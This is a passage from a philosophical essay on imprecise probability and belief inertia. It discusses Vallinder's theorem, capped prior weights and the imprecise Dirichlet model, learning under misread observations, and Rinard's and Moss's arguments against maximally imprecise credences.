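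Suppose her representor contains every beta prior that gives heads an initial credence in (0.05, 0.95). After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, her spread is (0.05, 0.95) again. By the test of determinate belief, she isn't more confident that the next toss will land heads than that a fair die will land on six, because some members give heads a credence of 0.06. If all 1,000 tosses had landed heads, her spread would be (0.05, 1). She would be less precise about the next toss than she was at the start, because only the top of her spread would have moved.

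Narrowing the interval of initial credences doesn't help, even if it shrinks to a point. Suppose the set contains all of Carnap's methods, the beta priors with a prior mean of 1/2. The person starts with a precise credence of 0.5 in heads. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the members with small prior weights are close to 0.7, those with huge prior weights are close to 0.5, and the rest fill the space between, so her credences now span (0.5, 0.7). She began with no extreme credences and no disagreement about heads, and the evidence has produced disagreement that further tosses with the same frequency won't remove. This is good support for Bradley's diagnosis that high prior weights cause the problem and extreme prior means have little to do with it.

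These examples all use beta priors, but Joyce's restrictions allow curves of any shape, which makes the problem worse. Vallinder remarks that many members can move outside the starting interval in response to evidence, and a simple calculation shows how far. A member's curve could have two narrow humps, one at a chance of 0.97 and one at a chance of 0.01. Each hump holds half of the member's credence, except for a trace of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ spread evenly over all the chances from 0 to 1, which is enough to satisfy the first restriction. The member's starting credence in heads is 0.49, which is very moderate.

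Suppose the coin now lands heads 500 times in 1,000. Both humps fit this evidence very badly, but the one at 0.01 fits it worse, because the sequence is about 10²³⁴ times as probable if the chance of heads is 0.97 as it is if the chance is 0.01. The trace of credence near 0.5 is too small to matter. So almost all of the member's credence shifts to the hump at 0.97, and its credence in heads becomes about 0.97. The member started almost exactly in the middle and saw perfectly balanced evidence, but it ended up outside the interval (0.05, 0.95).

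We can put the humps wherever we like, as long as we make the trace small enough. With one hump at 0.999, the other at 0.0001 and a trace of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses takes a member from about 0.5 to about 0.999. Its mirror image, with heads and tails swapped, goes from about 0.5 to about 0.001. So if the person keeps *every* member that satisfies Joyce's two restrictions, this evidence will take her spread from (0.05, 0.95) to (0, 1), which is the maximal imprecision the repair was meant to avoid.

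### An example that was supposed to learn

Theorem 1 shows only that one pair of restrictions fails, so others might succeed. In the penultimate draft of his paper, Vallinder gives what he takes to be an example. Choose some number m, and let the representor contain all the beta priors for which

β/m ≤ α ≤ mβ

He writes that inductive learning will then be possible, but he doesn't give a proof. The claim appears to be wrong, because his own theorem applies to this set.

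The condition limits the ratio of α to β. If α is at most m times β, then the prior mean α/(α + β) is at most m/(m + 1). If α is at least β/m, then the prior mean is at least 1/(m + 1). The converses also hold, so the condition is equivalent to the prior mean lying between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1). It places no limit on the prior weight, α + β, because multiplying both α and β by a million, for example, leaves their ratio unchanged.

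For m = 19, the limits on the prior mean are 1/20 and 19/20, so the starting spread is [0.05, 0.95]. Beta(9400, 600) belongs to the set because 9,400 is about 15.7 times 600, which is less than 19 times. As before, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses move its mean from 0.94 to 0.9. For every other value strictly between 0.05 and 0.95, the formula from the proof gives a member with that mean after the same tosses.

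The set loses only its two endpoints. A member that starts at 0.95 moves at least slightly towards 0.5, and no member starts above 0.95 to take its place. The spread therefore goes from [0.05, 0.95] to (0.05, 0.95), and further tosses with the same frequency of heads don't change it. I don't think anyone would call the loss of two endpoints learning.

This doesn't damage Vallinder's larger argument. He needed the example only to show that some other restriction might succeed, and some do. Perhaps he meant to limit α and β themselves. If neither could be more than m, no member could have a prior weight above 2m, and Bradley shows that capping the prior weight is enough to make the set learn.

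## Which restricted sets of priors do learn?

Limiting the starting credences is enough for learning when the members of a representor disagree about only two hypotheses. If starting credences in Rinard's urn are limited to [0.01, 0.99], four green marbles raise the lowest odds on the all-green hypothesis from 1 to 99 to 10,000 to 99, a credence of about 0.99. Every other member's credence is higher, so the spread is less than 0.01.

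The person doesn't have to choose the limit very carefully. If the lowest member had started at one in a million, eight green marbles would have brought it to 0.99. She needs one more green marble for each tenfold cut in the lowest starting credence.

The method also works for longer finite lists of hypotheses if all members of the set share the same likelihoods. Suppose a coin's chance of heads must be a multiple of 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.9, and every member assigns each of these chances a prior credence of at least 0.01. If the observed tosses are a million times as likely under the true chance as under each rival, every member's credence in the true chance will rise above 0.999.

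Vallinder's theorem shows that if the chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, limiting the starting credence in heads isn't enough for the agent to learn. A prior in the set can meet that limit and still give almost no credence to chances near the observed frequency. Among beta priors, the ones that keep doing this longest as evidence comes in have enormous prior weights, so Bradley's solution is to limit the weight.

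### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Take the beta priors again. Keep every prior mean γ strictly between 0 and 1, but give all the members the same prior weight λ. After h heads in n tosses, a member's credence in heads on the next toss is (γλ + h)/(λ + n), as before. This is lowest when γ is close to 0 and highest when γ is close to 1, so the spread runs between

h/(n + λ) and (h + λ)/(n + λ)

and its width is λ/(n + λ).

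This set is the two-outcome case of the imprecise Dirichlet model. Dirichlet distributions generalize beta distributions to more than two outcomes. de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, trace the two-outcome version to Walley's 1991 book and the general one to his 1996 paper. Here is how the spread for heads changes when λ is 2.

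| Evidence | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 7/12, or about 0.583 | 9/12, or 0.75 | 1/6 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 500/1,002, or about 0.499 | 502/1,002, or about 0.501 | about 0.002 |

The person starts with a maximally imprecise credence about the next toss and still learns. Bradley points out that this model is a counterexample to Clinton Castro and Casey Hart's claim that credences spanning (0, 1) before the evidence must still span (0, 1) after it, whatever the evidence is. Learning here also doesn't require excluding extreme starting credences, since the set contains a member at every starting credence between 0 and 1.

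The model works because, after n tosses, every member is within λ/(n + λ) of the observed frequency. This limit is the same for all members, so they converge uniformly, unlike the set of all beta priors. With λ at 2, for example, 198 tosses bring the whole set within 0.01 of the frequency.

In exchange, the person has to start with some definite opinions about how the tosses are related. On the near-ignorance prior for the mystery coin, her credence that two tosses would differ could be as high as 1/2. In the Dirichlet model it can be at most λ/(2 + 2λ), which is 1/3 when λ is 2. Before seeing any tosses, she then determinately thinks that the first two are at least twice as likely to match as to differ. She can revise this opinion as she sees more tosses. After three heads and a tail, her spread for "the next two tosses will differ" goes from (0, 1/3) to about (0.24, 0.43).

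Bradley's version of the model sets a maximum for the prior weight, λ, and includes every smaller weight. This doesn't change the bounds for the next toss, but it can change them for predictions about several tosses. De Cooman and colleagues found that Walley's original version doesn't always become more cautious as λ increases, although people had often claimed that it does. For example, after one head and one tail, the spread for "the next two tosses will differ" is about (0.338, 0.339) if every member has a weight of 0.1, and about (0.343, 0.357) if every member has a weight of 0.5. The second spread is wider but doesn't contain the first. If the set includes all the weights below 0.5, its spread runs from about 0.333 to 0.357 and contains both.

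### Priors that aren't beta priors

The prior weight is a feature of beta priors, but a person might want her set to include densities of other shapes, such as ones with two humps. Such a set learns if every member's density stays between the same two positive numbers, m and M, at every possible chance.

To prove this, let f be the observed frequency of heads, and let L(x) be the probability of the observed tosses if the chance of heads is x. After the evidence, a member with density p has its credence spread around f, and the average distance of that credence from f is

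∫ |x − f| L(x) p(x) dx / ∫ L(x) p(x) dx

Replacing p(x) with M in the numerator and m in the denominator can only make this fraction larger. So the average distance is at most M/m times what it would be for the flat density, which is 1 everywhere. The flat density's average distance from f shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of tosses n grows, whatever f is. Since M/m is the same for all the members, the same shrinking bound applies to all of them. A member's credence in heads is its average chance, which can't be further from f than the average distance.

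If every density stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the starting spread for heads is [0.375, 0.625]. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the coin's bias is on average about 0.013 from 0.5 under the updated flat density, so the proof guarantees that every member's probability for heads is within 0.04 of 0.5. The actual spread is narrower, about 0.493 to 0.507.

Much looser bounds still allow learning. If densities may go as low as 0.01 and as high as 100, the starting spread is about [0.01, 0.99], and the same tosses still bring every member to between 0.45 and 0.55. Joyce's two restrictions allowed a similar starting spread but produced no learning, because they set no minimum density. A minimum of 0.01 rules out Beta(9400, 600), the member that stayed at 0.9.

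Bounded densities can't give a person a maximally imprecise credence about the next toss, because a density with a maximum height can't put all its credence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The Dirichlet model can give a person such a credence, and nearly all its densities violate the bounds. When λ is 2, every density except the flat one rises without limit at one end and falls to zero at the other. So each condition is sufficient for learning, but neither is necessary.

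In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved a more general result about sets of priors by extending a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from pairs of probability functions to sets. Suppose two probability functions agree about which events have probability 0, including events that concern the whole infinite sequence of observations. Blackwell and Dubins showed that, as both functions are updated on the same evidence, their predictions about everything still to be observed will, with probability 1, become almost the same.

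Their simplest case is a set whose members are all mixtures of the same finitely many functions. Updating a mixture gives a mixture of the updated functions, so the probability it gives any event stays between the lowest and highest that those functions give. For example, take Beta(1, 9), Beta(9, 1) and every mixture of the two. The spread for heads starts at [0.1, 0.9]. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two updated beta functions give heads probabilities of 501/1,010 and 509/1,010, so the spread is about [0.496, 0.504].

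For sets that need infinitely many generating functions, Schervish and Seidenfeld require the set to be compact. Roughly, this means that its members can't get closer and closer to a function that the set leaves out. The strength of their result depends on how one measures closeness.

The set of all beta priors doesn't satisfy these conditions. As the prior weight increases, the members approach functions that treat the tosses as independent, and those functions aren't in the set. Adding them wouldn't help, because they and the beta priors assign probability 0 to different events. For example, a function that treats the tosses as independent, with a 0.94 probability of heads each time, assigns probability 1 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.94, while every beta prior assigns it probability 0.

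### Relabelling, merging and the box factory

Many sets of priors allow learning, so anyone who chooses the Dirichlet model needs another reason to prefer it. Its defenders usually appeal to how the model behaves when someone describes the possibilities differently.

The principle of indifference failed for the urn of unknown colours because its answer depended on the list of colours. De Cooman and colleagues call a way of making predictions "representation insensitive" if its predictions don't depend on such choices. Renaming the categories or merging several into one shouldn't change the predictions. Swapping the categories' labels shouldn't change them either if the person has no reason to distinguish the categories.

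No single prior can meet all these requirements. If the labels are interchangeable, all k colours must have the same lower bound. Each prior in the set gives the k colours credences that add up to 1, so the shared lower bound is at most 1/k. If merging and splitting the other colours makes no difference to black, black must have the same lower bound on a list of two colours, eleven colours or a million, so that bound must be 0. By the same reasoning, the lower bound for "not black" is 0, so the upper bound for black is 1. Before any evidence, a representation-insensitive credence in black must therefore be maximally imprecise.

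The Dirichlet model meets the requirements after evidence too. With k colours, each member has a starting credence tᵢ in each colour i, and the starting credences add up to 1. After n draws, nᵢ of them of colour i, the member's credence that the next marble will have that colour is

(λtᵢ + nᵢ) / (λ + n)

If the person merges white and red into one category, she adds the two starting credences together and the two counts together, and the denominator stays the same. The result is a member of the Dirichlet model for the shorter list of categories.

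Suppose seven of ten marbles drawn from the urn, with replacement, are black. With λ at 2, the spread for black on the next draw runs from 7/12 to 9/12, however the person classifies the other three marbles. Someone with a single flat prior in effect adds one imaginary marble for each category. If their categories are "black" and "not black", their credence in black is 8/12 (about 0.67). If they use the eleven basic colour terms, their credence is 8/21 (about 0.38).

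Bradley uses the same feature to answer van Fraassen's puzzle about the box factory. Someone who divides side lengths into two equal intervals and someone who divides face areas into four categorise the same boxes differently. On the Dirichlet model, both start with a spread of (0, 1) for "the next box will have sides of no more than 1 metre". If seven of the first ten boxes are that small, both move to the spread from 7/12 to 9/12. With flat priors, the first person would have a credence of 8/12 and the second 8/14.

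Bradley's answer depends on treating two kinds of symmetry differently. A box has sides of no more than 1 metre exactly when its faces are no more than 1 square metre, so every member of the set must give those two claims the same credence. The person does not know that long sides are as likely as short ones. She has no reason to favour either, so it is enough for the set as a whole to treat them symmetrically. A member that gives short sides a credence of 0.9 is acceptable because another member gives long sides 0.9.

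This removes the contradiction, but before the first box arrives it does so by giving no information about how large the box will be. The model also treats neighbouring lengths as no more alike than black and white, whereas most people would take their closeness into account. If the person cuts the side lengths into intervals a millimetre wide and sees a thousand boxes just under and just over 1 metre, the lower bound for an empty interval between them is still 0.

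Representation insensitivity also supports the Dirichlet model less than it may appear to. de Cooman and colleagues offer it as a principle that people might want to adopt, but don't defend it for every situation. They also show that infinitely many other systems satisfy it, including some that no one would want to use. One of these assumes only that the draws are exchangeable, and evidence never changes its bounds. Under another, a person who has seen one black marble is certain that the next will be black. If she then sees a white one, her credence in black widens to the full range from 0 to 1 and stays there as long as she draws only black and white marbles.

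De Cooman and colleagues disproved a conjecture that the Dirichlet model was the only system to combine representation insensitivity with a second principle, called specificity. Suppose the person has drawn five red marbles, two green ones and three of other colours, and a friend who has glimpsed the next marble tells her only that it is red or green. Under specificity, she can now ignore the three other marbles, so her probability for red ranges from 5/9 to 7/9 when λ is 2. The researchers had to add a third, more technical condition to single out the Dirichlet model's predictions for the next observation as the most cautious ones. So the invariance argument explains the model's appeal, but it doesn't show that a person with no evidence must use it.

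### What the person has to assume

Someone who accepts the model still has to choose λ, and representation insensitivity doesn't help, since every value of λ satisfies it. The choice matters a great deal in small samples.

| Prior weight λ | Spread after 7 heads in 10 | Spread after 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| 100 | 0.064 to 0.973 | 0.636 to 0.727 |
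| 10,000 | 0.001 to 1.000 | 0.064 to 0.973 |

Any finite λ lets the person learn eventually, but it takes 9λ tosses to narrow the spread to 0.1. That is 18 tosses if λ is 2 and 90,000 if λ is 10,000. A very small λ lets a little evidence change beliefs too much. If λ is 0.1, a single head raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.91. The philosopher Patrick Maher has argued for a value of 2 in Carnap's methods, while Bradley thinks the choice expresses how much risk of error a person will accept. Justifying a particular cap on λ matters most to evidentialists, who want the evidence alone to settle what they believe.

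The model also assumes exchangeability, which means that only the number of heads matters, not their order. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for a thousand tosses, starting with heads. Anyone watching would expect heads next, but the Dirichlet model with λ at 2 gives heads a probability between 0.499 and 0.501. The model would also fail to detect that a machine was slowly wearing out. Statisticians have developed weaker assumptions that allow for some kinds of order, and Bradley notes that some of these now have versions for sets of priors. But a person has to assume some structure before she can learn anything from the data, and she may be as ignorant about the structure as about the coin.

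An agent with a set of beta priors cannot become confident in a universal generalization. Every beta prior spreads its credence over a continuous range of chances and gives none to a chance of exactly 1, so every member of the set has a credence of 0 that the coin will land heads on every toss for ever, and no evidence can change this. With λ at 2, a thousand heads in a row raise the lower bound for heads on the next toss to 0.998, but the lower bound for heads on all of the next thousand tosses is only about 1/4, and for longer runs it falls towards 0.

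One could also require every member to give a credence of at least 0.01 to the chance being exactly 1. If the rest of a member's credence follows the flat prior, 9,800 heads in a row will raise a credence of 0.01 to 0.99. But the model also has members with a prior mean extremely close to 1, and the rest of their credence already gave such a run a probability of almost 1. For them, the run is hardly any evidence that the chance is exactly 1. However long the run, some members still have a credence barely above 0.01 in the generalization, so its lower bound doesn't move. The cap on the prior weight prevents inertia about the next toss, but learning general laws requires further restrictions.

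### A small chance of misreading

The most serious limit on the Dirichlet model concerns observation. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) consider a person who can't see the outcomes she cares about and has to rely on an imperfect indicator. Their main example is a medical test. Each patient is ill or healthy, the proportion of ill people is unknown, and the test has known false positive and false negative rates.

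If both error probabilities are above zero, however small, a person who starts with the Dirichlet model never learns anything about whether the next patient is ill. Her spread is (0, 1) before the first test result and stays (0, 1) after any number of results.

The coin example shows why if we suppose that someone writes down the wrong face 1% of the time. The table shows four members of the Dirichlet model with λ = 2 and their credence in heads on the next toss after one head.

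| Starting credence in heads | After a head, with no misreadings | After a recorded head, with 1% misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.663 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.031 |
| 0.000001 | 0.333 | 0.00003 |

The errors hardly affect the moderate members, but they make a large difference to the member in the last row, which starts with more than 99.99% of its credence on chances of heads below one in a million. If the coin really lands heads, those chances fit the evidence so badly that they lose most of their credence, and the member's credence in heads jumps to about 1/3. A *recorded* head is much weaker evidence against those chances, because even a coin that never lands heads will produce one with probability 0.01. For this member, a recording error is a much more likely explanation than a real head.

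More records don't solve the problem, because the set always has more extreme members. If a coin never lands heads, recording 500 heads in 1,000 tosses would take 500 misreadings. The probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰², which is above zero. A member that started with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in heads is still below 10⁻²⁹⁰ after those tosses. Mirror-image members are just as close to 1, and the rest fill the space between.

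The same inertia occurs in Rinard's urn, where the evidence also has a positive probability on both hypotheses. The Dirichlet model avoids this inertia when observation is perfect, because observing a head has probability 0 if the chance of heads is 0, and observing a tail has probability 0 if the chance is 1. If tosses can be misread, neither probability is 0. Capping the prior weight doesn't help, because the priors that cause the inertia have ordinary weights and extreme means.

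Piatti and colleagues prove that the problem extends well beyond this model. If a person's near-ignorance prior is maximally imprecise about a quantity that depends continuously on the unknown chances, she stays maximally imprecise about it after any evidence whose probability is positive and varies continuously with those chances. A similar result holds for measurements on a continuous scale with normally distributed errors.

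They also work out exactly when the Dirichlet model escapes belief inertia. The lower bound on the probability that the next patient is ill rises above 0 only if the person sees a result that no healthy patient could produce, and the upper bound falls below 1 only if she sees a result that no ill patient could produce. Suppose a test never gives false positives but sometimes misses the disease. One positive result raises the lower bound, but the upper bound stays at 1 no matter how many negative results she sees.

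Someone with a single flat prior can ignore an error rate of one in a million, as statisticians routinely do, because it barely changes her conclusions. With a near-ignorance prior, the same error rate can prevent her from learning at all, and Piatti and colleagues argue that almost every real observation carries some risk of error.

They consider three ways around the result. A person might try to predict the next *record* instead of the actual outcome. If she knows that 1% of the records are wrong, the chance of a recorded head must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and a Dirichlet prior rescaled to that range leaves her credences spread from 0.01 to 0.99 no matter how many records she sees. She might instead apply the ordinary Dirichlet model to the records, as if the chance of a recorded head could be anything from 0 to 1, and then convert the result into a credence about real heads. This can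 produce impossible credences. After ten recorded tails, the lower bound for a recorded head is 0, which converts to a credence of about −0.01 in a real head.

The remaining option is to pretend that the records are perfect, as people who apply the model generally do. Piatti and colleagues think this is hard to justify but acknowledge that it has given useful results in several applications. They leave the conflict between theory and practice as an open problem. The practice may work partly because ignoring the errors gives nearly the same answers as allowing for them but leaving out the most extreme priors.

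Piatti and colleagues also suggest leaving out those priors, and in their preliminary experiments this restored learning. Suppose that every member has a prior weight of 2 and a starting credence in heads between 0.01 and 0.99, and that the person allows for the 1% of misreadings. After 500 recorded heads in 1,000 tosses, her spread is about 0.499 to 0.501, the same as if she had read every toss correctly. The limit on starting credences was neither necessary nor sufficient when she could see the coin clearly, but it becomes necessary once she can misread it. She still needs the limit on prior weight. In Bradley's version of the model, she would need a minimum weight as well as a maximum, because members with tiny weights are nearly certain that the coin always lands the same way.

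The repair removes the maximally imprecise starting credence, and this removes much of the case for the Dirichlet model. If every colour of marble must start with a credence of at least 0.01, a category that merges ten colours starts with at least 0.1, so the person's opinions again depend on her list of colours. Piatti and colleagues accept that the new limit would be arbitrary and suggest looking for principles that would naturally lead to a slightly narrower set.

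## Is the inability to learn a fault, or the right response to complete ignorance?

All the repairs so far remove probability functions from the representor, but a person with no evidence may wonder what justifies this. She could keep them all and accept that she can't learn. Joyce (2010) takes this view of someone who knows nothing about a coin. He argues that learning from tosses requires a prior view about how the results should change your mind, and a person this ignorant has no settled view about that either. It's hard to blame her for not responding to a run of heads if she has no idea what it would show.

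Levi also thought that a rational person could be this noncommittal. In a passage Elga quotes, Levi wrote that a maximally indeterminate judgement may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any definite number would be arbitrary given the evidence.

### How ignorant does she have to be?

Bradley accepts belief inertia in cases of complete ignorance. To learn about B from A, a person needs some constraint on her credence in B given A, and she can't find one if she doesn't know what A and B stand for.

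A precise credence wouldn't help her. Suppose she has no reason to favour any sequence of ten tosses, so she gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a credence of 1/1,024. After nine heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in tails, and they are still equally likely. Her credence in a tenth head is 1/2, as it was before the first toss. Bradley credits Carnap with pointing out in 1950 that giving every sequence the same credence makes the tosses independent.

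Bradley also cites a theorem of Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda. Roughly, the vacuous prior is the only coherent state of belief that, taken as a whole, stays the same under every way of relabelling or merging the possibilities. Someone who has no reason to distinguish any possibility from any other must therefore have the vacuous prior, and so their beliefs will be inert.

As Bradley says, we are almost never completely ignorant. Bradley's fallback claim, that we can at least always make some provisional assumptions about how the propositions are related, is much weaker. A person can always assume that the order of some strange signals doesn't matter, but that gives her no reason to believe it. She does have reasons to believe it about coin tosses, and Bradley thinks that inertia in this kind of structured ignorance is a fault. Vallinder holds that even people who tolerate inertia in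 a few cases should reject it as a general condition.

Joyce's defence fits cases of structured ignorance badly. In Rinard's urn example, the person knows exactly how strongly a green marble supports the all-green hypothesis. In the mystery coin example, she doesn't know how much a head should raise her credence in another head, but every credence function in her set makes another head at least as probable after the first.

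She also has a much stronger opinion about the coin. Whatever its chance of heads, the probability is more than 0.99 that the proportion of heads in 1,000 tosses will be within 0.05 of that chance. Before the first toss, each member's credence that this will happen is an average of these probabilities, so it is also more than 0.99.

If the coin lands heads 500 times, "the proportion is within 0.05 of the chance" amounts to "the chance is between 0.45 and 0.55", and her credence in that ranges from 0 to 1. The stubborn prior from Vallinder's theorem, Beta(9400, 600), gives it almost no credence after these tosses, while the flat prior gives it a credence near 1. The same would have happened with any other number of heads. Before the tosses, then, she was almost sure that the proportion would be within 0.05 of the chance, but could have predicted that she would lose this confidence.

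So she does have some view about what the tosses would show. Joyce could reply that confidence in a method doesn't always carry over to each of its results, a question statisticians have long argued about. That would be a good reply if she had a reason to think these 1,000 tosses were untypical, but she has none.

Roger White finds immovable credences unacceptable. His reaction is most convincing when the agent has plenty of evidence. If she has watched a coin land heads about half the time in a million tosses, her initial ignorance no longer excuses her lack of an opinion.

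### Stubborn members and stubborn sets

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, treats inertia as a kind of stubbornness. Bayesians often forbid a credence of 1 in an empirical claim that could turn out false, because conditionalization can never lower it. Moss thinks a spread of credences that evidence can't move is irrational for the same reason. She argues on behalf of defenders of imprecise credences and doesn't try to prove that such credences are ever required, or even permissible.

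The difficulty is that all the members of a credal set may be open-minded, as in the set of all beta priors. Checking them one at a time would then reveal nothing wrong with any of them.

Moss therefore distinguishes two kinds of requirement. A requirement is pointwise if there is some set S of probability functions such that a representor meets the requirement exactly when all its members belong to S. "Have a credence of 0.5 that this fair coin will land heads" is pointwise, because S can be the set of all functions that give heads 0.5. All other requirements are global. "Have at least one member that gives heads 0.5" is global, because a representor whose two members give heads 0.4 and 0.5 meets it but would stop meeting it if the second were removed. Removing members can't make a representor violate a pointwise requirement.

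She compares global requirements to things that people do as a group. Several people can lift a piano together even if none of them could lift it alone. Similarly, a marching band can follow a director's order to spread out and fill a football field, though no single player could.

The requirement to be able to learn the coin's chance of heads is global. If it were pointwise, S would have to contain every beta prior, because a representor with any one beta prior as its only member can learn. The representor that contains every beta prior would then meet the requirement, even though it can't learn.

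Bradley replies that the beta priors don't need a global rule, because a cap on the prior weight is enough and the cap is pointwise. Each member passes or fails the test "no weight above 100" by itself. He is right, but this doesn't refute Moss. Any finite cap would let the person learn, so being able to learn requires only that there be some cap, and that requirement is global. Choosing a cap of 100 instead of 1,000 requires a further reason.

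Bradley suggests choosing λ based on the person's attitude to risk. She might require her lower bound for heads to reach a certain level after a certain amount of evidence. In the Dirichlet model, ten heads in ten tosses give a lower bound of 10/(10 + λ). If she wants that bound to be at least 1/2, λ can be at most 10.

This works only because the model contains every prior mean for each weight it allows. Suppose she started with all the beta priors and threw out those that assign heads a probability below 1/2 after ten heads. A prior with a mean of 0.94 and a weight of 10 billion would pass the test, and priors like it are enough to cause inertia. To get a cap from her attitude to risk, she also has to require that if one prior mean appears with a given weight, every other mean does too. That requirement is global, since removing one member can violate it. So although Bradley's cap is pointwise,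 his argument for choosing a particular cap relies on a global requirement.

Whether inertia counts as stubbornness depends on what is wrong with dogmatic certainty. If the dogmatist's mistake is to hold an opinion that goes beyond the evidence, an agent with maximally imprecise credences doesn't make it, because she has no opinion. If the mistake is to be unresponsive to evidence, she does make it, but to a lesser degree. Drawing a white marble from Rinard's urn would still lead her to rule out the all-green hypothesis, whereas someone already certain of that hypothesis couldn't conditionalize on the draw.

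The mystery coin supports Moss's side. The person with the full spread began with a well-founded opinion about how closely the tosses would match the chance, then lost it without learning anything that counted against it. This also seems to violate Reflection, the principle that your present beliefs should agree with the beliefs you expect to have after learning more. Moss also uses global requirements to defend imprecise credences against that charge.

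### GREEN and MYSTERY

Rinard also argues, without appealing to learning, that nobody should have the full spread. In Rinard's example, Candace knows of two urns. She is certain that GREEN contains only green marbles but has no information about the colours in MYSTERY. Someone will draw one marble at random from each. Candace should be certain, or very nearly certain, that the marble from GREEN will be green. She should be nowhere near certain that the marble from MYSTERY will be green, since for all she knows the marbles are all red, or half yellow and half lavender. So she should be more confident of green from GREEN than of green from MYSTERY.

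If she is determinately more confident of getting green from GREEN than from MYSTERY, every member of her representor must assign a higher probability to green from GREEN. No member can assign probability 1 to green from MYSTERY, because no probability is higher than 1. So her spread for green from MYSTERY can't be [0, 1].

Some people think that a rational person is never certain of anything empirical. Rinard answers that Candace could have the best possible evidence about GREEN, and that this should still make her more confident that the marble from GREEN is green than that the marble from MYSTERY is. She also points out that anyone would rather have a gift of $10,000 if the marble from GREEN is green than if the marble from MYSTERY is. Weatherson's version of the view concerns people with no empirical information, who couldn't know what is in GREEN, so for them Rinard replaces the claim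 about GREEN with a simple tautology.

The obvious reply is to use the open interval (0, 1) instead. Rinard argues against this with a third urn, which holds a million marbles, one white and the rest green. Candace's credence that a marble from this urn will be green should be exactly 0.999999. She is still far more confident of this than of green from MYSTERY, so every member of her credal set must give green from MYSTERY less than 0.999999. Her credence in green from MYSTERY therefore can't be (0, 1), which contains numbers above that.

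The third urn gives Rinard's argument an advantage over a similar one that Miriam Schoenfield developed independently. Schoenfield observes that if Q entails P but P doesn't entail Q, a person with no empirical evidence should be more confident of P. A member that gives P a probability of 0 can't give Q a lower one, so P and Q can't both have the spread [0, 1]. But they can both have the spread (0, 1), as heads on one toss and heads on two tosses can.

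The practical mistake that Rinard has found in the full spread (0, 1) amounts to less than a cent. Candace can have either $10,000 if the marble from the million-marble urn is green, or $10,000 if the marble from MYSTERY is. The first gift has an expected value of $9,999.99. The second is worth slightly more on the members with the highest credence in green from MYSTERY, but always less than $10,000. Adding one cent to the first gift therefore makes it worth more on every member.

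This small difference matters a great deal for learning, however. Rinard's argument also applies at the other end of the spread. Someone with no information about whether an urn is all green should presumably be more confident that it is than that she'll draw the only white marble from an urn of a million. Every credence function in her set then starts with a credence of more than one in a million in the all-green hypothesis, so this comparison rules out exactly the members that prevented learning in Rinard's other urn example.

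### Why would anyone want the full spread?

One of two motives Rinard discusses for maximally imprecise credences is the thought that someone with no evidence about a proposition has no grounds for excluding any credence function based on the probability it gives that proposition. She agrees that evidence helps determine which functions belong in the set, but denies that every function belongs when there is no evidence. She thinks the right response to a lack of evidence is to be uncertain, and a person can't be uncertain about MYSTERY while leaving it open that she is 99.99999% sure of green.

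The other motive comes from objective chances. If Candace knew that the chance of green was 0.3, every member should assign green a credence of 0.3. For all she knows, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, so it may seem that she should keep a member for each value. This rule would guarantee inertia for a coin, because no finite run of heads and tails rules out any chance strictly between 0 and 1.

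Rinard thinks the rule confuses ruling out a chance with dropping the members whose credence in green equals that chance. Ruling out a chance of 0.9999999 means having a credence of 0 in "the chance is 0.9999999". Candace can drop every member whose credence in green is 0.9999999 while that chance remains possible according to all the others. For example, the flat prior for a coin has a credence of 1/2 in heads but rules out no range of chances.

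Joyce and Weatherson also reject the rule, although both have defended the full spread. In Joyce's example, as Rinard adapts it, a fair coin toss determines whether Candace gets an urn of blue balls or an urn of red ones, and she doesn't see the result. Once the coin has landed, the chance of drawing a blue ball is either 0 or 1, but her credence in blue should still be exactly 0.5, and no member of her credal set needs to assign it 0 or 1.

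The answer to the first motive is less decisive. Someone who shares Joyce's view could say that "be far from certain" is itself an opinion about MYSTERY and needs evidence like any other. But then they have to deny that Candace should be more confident of green from the million-marble urn, which few people would want to do.

### What if we read the set differently?

Rinard's argument assumes the supervaluationist reading of a representor, which relies on agreement among all its members. She says she knows of no other reading that would save the full spread, though she allows that someone might develop one.

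Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, describes an alternative that Schoenfield and Mark Kaplan have used. If some members of a person's set rank A above B, others rank B above A and others rank them equally, then it is false that she is more confident of A, false that she is more confident of B, and false that she is equally confident of both. This makes things worse for the full spread, because Candace is now definitely not more confident of the million-marble urn than of MYSTERY, whereas the supervaluationist reading left that indeterminate.

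A defender might do better to appeal to betting prices, as Walley does. With a spread of (0, 1), Candace won't pay anything for a ticket that wins a dollar if the marble from MYSTERY is green, but she'll pay almost a dollar for the same ticket on the million-marble urn. In that sense, she treats the two urns very differently. But if she is offered either ticket for free, the members of her credal set still don't all rank the same one higher.

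### Describing a belief only by its limits

Replacing Candace's full spread with a single number would be falsely precise. So would replacing it with a narrower interval, because the interval would need exact endpoints. A credence of 0.00000001 in green from MYSTERY is clearly too low to be hers, but no exact number separates the credences that are clearly not hers from those that possibly are.

Rinard compares this to the vagueness of "tall". If we sort heights into definitely tall, borderline and definitely not tall, we need a sharp line between definitely tall and borderline, and there doesn't seem to be one. Even if we keep adding borderline cases of the borderline cases without end, there is still a line between heights that are tall without qualification and those that aren't. Letting functions belong to the set to various degrees doesn't help either, because we'd still need a sharp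 line between functions that belong to degree 1 and those that belong to a lower degree.

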